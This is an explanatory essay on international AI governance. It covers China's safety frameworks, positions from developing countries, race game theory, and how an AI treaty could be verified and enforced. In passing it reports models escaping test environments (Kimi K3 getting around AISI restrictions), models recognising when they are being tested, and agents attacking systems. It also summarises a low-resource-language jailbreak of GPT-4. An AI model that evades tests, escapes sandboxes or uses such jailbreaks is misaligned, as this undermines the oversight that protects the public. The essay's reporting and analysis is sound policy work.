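| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Guidance | Nearly every kind of AI risk | Discusses loss of control and self-improving AI |
| Standard on agent safety | Mandatory once finished | Safety of AI agents | Depends on the final text |

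China's current binding rules for companies barely address catastrophic risk, and the documents that discuss it most fully are non-binding guidance. Under the 2023 measures, a company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The technical standard for those assessments lists 31 risks, mostly concerning political content, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights. The measures also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. If an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing, occurred in China, the measures would therefore not apply, but China's hacking laws would.

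In effect, China already requires permission before a public chatbot can launch. By March 2025, the authorities had registered 346 generative AI services, so checks before release are compatible with a busy industry. But testing political content is very different from testing whether a model can take over a network, so Chinese companies' experience is weak evidence of what the second kind of test would cost.

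The guidance goes much further. The 2024 framework said nobody could rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), it covered both loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction, and called for agreed guidelines on catastrophic risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought China was trying to advance frontier safety without heavy-handed regulation.

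*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people might be unable to predict or control the pace and direction. Yet it also calls innovation the "first priority". For agents, it recommends measures that OhmyNews compares to the way an employer manages staff. Each agent would have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person would approve risky actions, and someone would cancel its credentials when the agent is taken out of use.

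The framework is voluntary, but it may still influence companies. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. China has also begun drafting a mandatory standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the world's first, according to The Standard. Unlike Anthropic, China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside companies.

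### Human control and open weights

Xi wants AI to stay under human control and wants countries to encourage open source. These aims conflict for the most capable models, because a developer can't withdraw weights it has published. The Straits Times reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of an AISI test environment in August 2026. Chinese models can evidently do some of the things that alarmed people about American models.

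There are still good reasons for China's policy. Security teams can inspect and adapt open models, and a ministry that runs one on its own computers can keep using it regardless of what the American or Chinese government decides. Anthropic's users, by contrast, lost access to two models in June 2026 when an American order led the company to switch them off. However, the ministry would still depend on foreign companies for chips and better versions of the model.

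China may soon restrict open models somewhat. Framework 3.0 sets out what people who download and use them may not do. Schaefer expects more testing of capabilities before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. She points out that companies also have a commercial reason to stop publishing weights, because frontier models are expensive to train and closed ones are easier to charge for. If Chinese developers stop, it may be hard to tell whether safety was the reason.

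### Concern and strategy

The best evidence that Beijing's concern is sincere is that its warnings began early. Chinese regulators described loss of control two years before the incidents of summer 2026, in technical documents that few foreigners read. An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website said the 2025 framework was meant to guard against threats to human survival. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, called for particular vigilance about models that escape test environments and attack real systems.

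The Chinese government also has selfish reasons to worry. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that month that American models such as Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure. The government also places a high value on political control, so it would probably not welcome a machine that no one can control.

Other evidence suggests that China's position is strategic. On 14 September, after American AI executives called for slower development, the state newspaper China Daily described their appeals as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering" the same day. A day later he called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported. The two statements are consistent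 if Guo objected to who was proposing the limits, but they also suggest that Beijing is more willing to accept warnings about AI when it issues them itself.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, told DigiChina that Chinese leaders gave foundation model safety a low priority while China's own models lagged. Now that those models are close to the frontier, China has more to gain abroad from looking responsible. Schaefer thinks free Chinese models give China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology.

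Xi's emphasis also varies with his audience. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI an engine of growth and did not mention its dangers (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). But in talks in Shenzhen he called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). That week the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. China's objections to such controls are somewhat selective, since it has threatened to withhold crucial exports of its own, as The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI* notes.

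Beijing attacked American executives who wanted to slow down, partly because their plan left China out. This fits badly with one crude version of the strategic reading, in which Beijing talks about safety only to slow the Americans down. China seems to be trying harder to avoid limits on itself than to impose them on others. Both motives are probably real. Beijing's concessions would reveal more than its speeches, for example if it stopped a leading Chinese company from publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

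### The access argument

For countries with no frontier developer, the usual argument for international cooperation runs as follows:

1. AI can bring large benefits, especially where doctors, teachers and engineers are scarce.
2. A few countries and companies control the chips, data and best models.
3. Left alone, other countries will get the benefits late, on terms they can't influence.
4. International cooperation can change this.

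None of these premises is about catastrophe. The first depends on how much AI adds to growth, which economists dispute. The second is clearly true of computing capacity, most of which is in the United States and China. The third is partly true. Cheap and open models reach poor countries quickly, but they may work badly in local languages, and other governments can cut off access to the best models.

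The fourth premise is the weakest, because little money is available. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, António Guterres said AI's future could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires", The Telegraph India reported. He proposed a $3 billion global fund for AI skills and computing. Analysts expected the largest technology companies to invest over 200 times as much that year.

China's offer is also modest. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, or about 37 for each of the 134 members of the Group of 77, the UN's main bloc of developing countries. Over the previous two years, a Chinese-backed group at the UN had trained or hosted nearly 200 representatives at three workshops, according to People's Daily's *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends*. Xi's promise to share a weather-warning system with 30 countries may do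 more good, because its warnings can help people who have never used a computer.

Wider access can increase the danger of misuse, depending on what people get access to. A clinic that uses a model through its developer's website adds very little risk, while publishing the weights of a model that can attack power grids adds a lot. Access to the expertise needed to test models probably makes everyone safer.

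Countries could also accept safety rules in exchange for access to AI. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. A similar bargain on AI might attract governments that care little about extinction. It would be harder to design, since hospitals and hackers can use the same AI model.

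### India and the New Delhi summit

India has perhaps the most developed case for putting innovation first. In November 2025 its electronics and IT ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. One of the seven principles in the guidelines is "innovation over restraint", meaning that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should take priority over caution. The guidelines stated that no separate AI law was needed at that stage, because existing laws on data, consumers and crime already cover many harms. They recommended voluntary measures, a national database of AI incidents and a risk framework suited to Indian conditions.

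The reasoning behind India's guidelines is that the country has more to lose by missing AI's benefits than by regulating late, and that it can fill gaps in the law as they appear. This works well for harms that develop gradually. But "other things being equal" leaves out the hard case, an innovation with a small chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The guidelines list loss of control among the risks and include a principle on safety and resilience, but they don't say what should happen when safety conflicts with innovation.

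India has also imposed binding rules to address a harm that is already occurring. In February 2026 it required platforms to label AI-generated content and gave them three hours to remove unlawful material after an official order. Its preference for innovation is therefore strongest where the danger is speculative, as it is with most catastrophic risks.

The New Delhi summit had similar priorities. Around 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed its closing declaration. It dealt mainly with access to AI resources, skills, science and economic growth, and established a voluntary charter on spreading AI more widely. On safety, it supported a shared collection of tools and good practices. AI companies separately promised to share data on how people use AI and to improve tests in more languages.

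The summit shows that the United States and China can both sign a text that requires no concessions. Such a text is useful for cooperation on skills, but it is weak evidence that the signatories could agree on limits. India hasn't rejected safety work, since Britain plans to develop international standards with it and other countries.

### Brazil's call for regulation

Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that AI and large technology companies need regulation, and warned against technology without rules, transparency or ethical limits, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). These concerns are mainly about the power of companies and the rights of citizens.

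Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. The bill would ban some uses, impose duties on high-risk ones, and allow fines of up to 50 million reais (roughly $9 million) per violation. Like the EU's law, it mostly regulates uses such as hiring and credit.

Brazil also has a reason to want other countries to regulate alongside it. In July 2025, the United States opened a trade investigation into Brazil that covered its treatment of American social media companies. A rule is easier to defend against such pressure if many countries adopt it. This argument for common rules is based on equality between states, so it would hold even if AI posed no risk of catastrophe.

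### African concerns about exclusion and capacity

Several African leaders fear that their countries will miss out on AI and that foreigners will control whatever AI they do get. At the Security Council in September 2025, Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary technology regulations, WSOC-TV reported. He blamed weak laws and regulation, and saw a threat to Africa's digital sovereignty. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted the Council to ensure that armed forces use AI only with human oversight.

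The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) makes development its main aim but also includes reducing risks. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments backed a proposed $60 billion fund for AI. Raising that much would be very difficult, but the proposal shows that these governments see a lack of money as a main obstacle.

An international body could test AI models for countries with weak regulators, much as the World Health Organization checks the quality of many medicines and vaccines. Countries that can't run those checks themselves often rely on the WHO's results. Without shared testing of AI models, a small country would have to hire scarce specialists, trust the developer or do without the tests.

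Such a body would need to do more than repeat American or British tests. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. When an attacker could try several of these languages, 79% of the requests got past GPT-4's safeguards, compared with less than 1% in English. Developers have improved their models since then, but the experiment shows that a safety test in one language can miss a danger in another. Better testing in African languages would improve both access and safety.

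### Whether a focus on safety harms developing countries

American officials say a focus on speculative risks shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Nigeria's vice-president, who complained of "paranoia", came closest to agreeing. India's guidelines also give the claim some support, since they treat excessive caution as a drawback.

Most of the other governments describe a different problem. Algeria's minister complained that Africa has too little regulation, and Lula also wants more regulation. Congo's foreign minister objected to having little part in writing the standards. The leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed the September 2026 call for mandatory tests before release. Liberia's ambassador told the Security Council that countries must avoid regulating too much or too little, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*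 (2026).

These are only a few governments, and a speech at the UN may not reflect what a country's businesses or patients want. A health ministry might also come to regret a safety rule that delayed a useful product. But in their own statements, developing countries blame their exclusion mostly on a lack of money, computing power and influence.

The American claim is more convincing if it is about attention. Small countries can send only a few diplomats to AI negotiations, so discussing AI takeover leaves them less time for data centres or training. This may be why the summit agenda moved towards development when India became host. Negotiators could reduce the conflict by choosing measures that serve both safety and development, such as shared testing. Requiring every country to build its own version of AISI would worsen it, because the poorest countries would have to divert scarce money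 and specialists.

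## Whether an international agreement could be checked and enforced

Countries can share tests and training without slowing their own AI development, but a limit on development would require them to slow down. The most common practical objection to a limit is that if a country slows down, its rival wins. Whether the objection holds depends on how dangerous people think the race is and how much they think the winner gains.

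### When racing pays

Suppose two countries each choose whether to race towards much more powerful AI or to hold back. If both hold back, they develop AI slowly and share the benefits, and each gets 60 points. If only one races, it gets 100 points and its rival gets 20. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 60 points on average. But any race may end in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. The table shows one country's average result, using these invented points.

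| The country's choice | 10% danger, rival holds back | 10% danger, rival races | 50% danger, rival holds back | 50% danger, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 18 | 60 | 10 |
| Race | 90 | 54 | 50 | 30 |

At 10% danger, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 54 points each, although they would have got 60 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At 50% danger, each country does better by doing the same as its rival, so the situation becomes an assurance game, in which either a race or mutual restraint can last once it begins.

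With these points, the switch comes at 40% danger, because a 60% chance of 100 is worth the same as a certain 60. It would come at a lower danger if the prize were smaller or the catastrophe worse. If winning were worth 70 and losing 50, the switch would come at about 14%. Catastrophe scores only slightly below losing to the rival in the table, but a government that scored it at −300 would prefer mutual restraint at any danger above 10%.

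Someone who accepts the "coin flip" that Christiano and Wiblin published for the fastest possible development is in the right half of the table. President Trump is firmly in the left half, because he calls the warnings a hoax and expects the leader in AI to win everything. His preference for racing follows logically from those beliefs, so the disagreement is over whether the beliefs are correct.

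If a country's rival races, holding back is the country's worst choice at either level of danger. Even people who want a worldwide halt accept this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

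In the table, an agreement has to do more when the danger is 10% than when it is 50%. At 50%, it mainly has to reassure each country that its rival will hold back, because a country that is more than two-thirds sure of this does better to hold back too. At 10%, the agreement also needs a penalty, because a country that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains 30 points by cheating. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two countries could manage without trust if cheating were easy enough to detect and had serious enough consequences for the cheater.

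### A model with degrees of caution

Real developers can also vary how carefully they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with *n* teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus *s* builds AI first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

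A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e*, for enmity, is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in those cases the change adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). No team can then do better by changing its own safety, and the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*), or zero if µ is at least *en*.

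The next table uses the paper's formulas with µ = 1, which means a team can close even the largest capability gap by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk of disaster if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

The risk rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It also rises when teams know about each other's progress, because a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. Inspections could therefore add to the risk by revealing to each country how close the other is. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that a country is keeping to a limit without revealing how good its models are.

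The model leaves out several important possibilities. It assumes that only one team can win and that every precaution slows a team down. In practice, protecting an AI system from theft makes it safer and also preserves its developer's lead. The model also doesn't let teams make binding agreements, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that coordination could let them escape the race.

### What inspectors would have to observe

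Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break verification into four tasks. Their study is a working paper from the research organisation RAND, without formal peer review, and it covers AI work that takes thousands of specialised chips several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that:

- developers trained and used their models in the way they declared;
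- those models meet the rules, for example by passing agreed tests;
- known data centres aren't also doing large amounts of undeclared work;
- there are no hidden data centres.

A party that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so the whole system is about as strong as its weakest part. The four tasks centre on chips because they are easier to track than electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms, which fit on a memory stick.

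Baker and colleagues describe six methods, each of which could in principle help with all four tasks.

| Method | How it would work | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign a record of the work they do | Attackers can probably defeat today's features |
| Taps on connections between chips | Inspectors compare the data traffic with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
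| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors check whether the declared work explains the power used, and rerun samples of it | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Hard to prove to other countries |

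The three methods that rely on people could start fairly soon. A country could probably get around the three technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. Security features in chips have a poor record. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and its competitor AMD's security features in 2024 alone. Fixing a flaw may mean replacing the chip, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

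*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record everything passing between a data centre's AI chips and the outside world. This could be simpler than monitoring every chip, but the design is so far only an outline, and it would not cover hidden data centres.

An AI project is hard to keep secret when many people know about it. OpenAI credited 287 people with work on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini. But AI agents now do a growing share of AI research, so a secret project may soon need far fewer people who could reveal it.

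Inspections also have to protect trade secrets, or companies and governments will refuse them. One solution is to test a model inside a secure computer that outputs only a pass or a fail. AISI has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic. The secure computer would confirm that a model passed the test, but the test could still be a poor one, and recent models often recognise when they are being tested.

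### Hidden data centres

The IAEA's experience in Iraq shows why inspectors need to check more than what a country declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. States responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

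Inspectors checking an AI agreement would start with large gaps in what they know about where chips are and who owns them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which located data centres holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them, leaving 4.5 million with no identified owner. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could find more. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

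New chips are much easier to follow. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three firms make the special memory used with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to manufacture the chips. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. China is building up its own chip industry, although AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying it is "probably many years behind". If China catches up, tracking will depend more on its cooperation.

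Hidden AI projects become harder to find each year because better algorithms reduce the computing they need. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 14 in six, and satellites could not detect 14 chips in an office. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of verification to fail as the necessary computing shrinks.

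Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification can indefinitely prevent dangerous abilities from spreading. They think it could be used to oversee frontier AI while people prepare defences. This is more modest than a permanent ban, but a few years could be enough to fix many security flaws.

### Four proposals

Some proposals need far less checking than others.

| Proposal | What countries would have to check | Must they find hidden data centres? |
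|---|---|---|
| Telling one another about serious incidents | Whether each country reports what it knows | No |
| Common tests before release | Whether the released model is the one that passed | No |
| A ban on using AI to build biological weapons | What users ask of models, and what laboratories do | Yes, and that wouldn't be enough |
| A halt on superintelligence | Chips, training and research worldwide | Yes |

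Incident notification needs some preparation, though it looks easy. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States and China would each first have to make large domestic AI companies report serious incidents. The two countries would then have to agree on a threshold for notification and probably assign technical staff. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that gets into websites without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

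A country could still hide an incident that had no outside victim. But breaking a promise to report incidents would harm the other side much less than breaking a promise to stop training, so countries can accept a notification agreement with much weaker checks.

Common tests, which Britain's Manchester Compact might include, would require inspectors to do only the first two of their four tasks. If the rule covered only models on sale, nobody would have to search for secret data centres, but it would not apply to models that a company uses only internally, such as those behind the Hugging Face attack.

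Dario Amodei's proposed ban on AI-built biological weapons would probably attract the most support, since few governments would defend such weapons in public. Compliance would be hard to check, because a specialised biological model may need few chips. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already prohibits countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons by any method, but it has no inspection system.

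The Soviet Union helped found that treaty and then secretly broke it on an enormous scale. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other countries had no right to inspect the site, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. An AI accident could similarly raise suspicion that a country was breaking a treaty, but other countries couldn't settle the question unless the treaty let them investigate.

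States spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared inspections would expose company secrets, and AI companies would have the same worry. A new ban would still be useful if it made every country require safeguards from AI developers and companies that sell synthetic DNA.

### The draft treaty to halt superintelligence

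The strongest of the four proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit where Scher and colleagues work. It builds on earlier drafts such as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these main rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
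- Training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep a cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored site.
- Researchers may not work on methods that advance towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to check.

The limit of 10^24 training operations is strict. California's SB 53 applies only above 10^26, a hundred times higher. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so nobody could train a model with that much computation again, although people could keep using existing ones. Inspectors would also have to monitor chips continuously, because 10,000 H100s could reach the limit in about three days, assuming a realistic rate of about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each chip.

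The rule on research is the most controversial. Scher and colleagues dislike it but consider it necessary, because better algorithms would otherwise make ever smaller groups of chips dangerous. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with such limits. MIRI's team estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so inspectors could interview many of them. But ideas are much easier to hide than data centres, and governments could use the same powers to silence critics.

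MIRI's team concedes that its plan would give up some of AI's benefits and the American lead, and could help authoritarian governments. It replies that without a treaty, one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. That comparison depends on superintelligence coming soon. Someone who doubts this would see the plan as accepting large, certain losses to avoid a remote danger.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises a related objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues at length that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but it argues much less fully that a treaty is the best way to prevent it or that countries must adopt one now. MIRI's team does answer the question of timing, arguing that chips are spreading and that nobody can reliably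 predict when a model will become dangerous.

As a middle course, Wagman proposes that countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as fast growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which work would slow or stop if those signs appeared. This would avoid stopping everything today because of a forecast. However, outsiders can't easily observe such signs, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show.

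### Who would punish a violation

Inspectors can report cheating, but governments have to respond to it. The IAEA mainly refers serious cases to the UN Security Council. Referral won't work against the United States or China, because either could veto any penalty the Council proposed.

Each side could instead threaten to start racing again. In the version of the race with 10% danger, a side that cheats gets 90 points if it succeeds, but only 54 if its rival notices in time and resumes at full speed. Holding back gets each side 60, so the threat deters cheating if the rival has more than about an 83% chance of noticing in time. This requires no court or world government. At 50% danger, cheating is a bad choice even without the threat.

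Noticing a violation in time is hard because a country that has kept its chips could break the treaty openly and move fast. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which might delay a violator by a decade or more, but decided against it because people would also lose the use of safe AI.

The coalition could limit chip exports to smaller countries, impose sanctions on them or disrupt a project directly. Baker and colleagues list cyberattacks and military strikes among the options. The threat of a strike is credible only against weaker states, because striking a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent.

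### What the United States and China have agreed

The agreements the United States and China reached in 2026 are near the weak end of this range. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts from the September summit. The texts match in substance but differ on the name.

| Subject | What the United States has confirmed | What China has confirmed |
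|---|---|---|
| Regular talks on risks and benefits (September) | In writing, as a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange by November 2026 | In writing, as an "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November 2026 |
| Channel for incidents (September) | In writing | In writing |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | Bessent described it in a television interview | Nothing in the written statements after the talks |

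The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "SI", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but China's text kept "AI". InfoCom reported that the governments announced the communication channel for AI incidents without giving a start date or explaining which incidents it would cover and what information they would share. It isn't clear whether the November exchange took place.

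Even so, a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power network, the Chinese government might take it for a deliberate attack unless the United States quickly explained what had happened. But China would have to believe the explanation, and neither country has agreed to let the other inspect anything.

The Shenzhen understanding is weaker. On 20 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne reported that he first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions", a much narrower promise. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included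 this in its written summary.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions. He fears that commanders under pressure will follow the AI unless clear limits define which decisions people must make. None of the methods for monitoring data centres would show whether an officer had weighed a decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, formerly of the US National Security Council, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve for now. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could at least put the Shenzhen understanding in writing.
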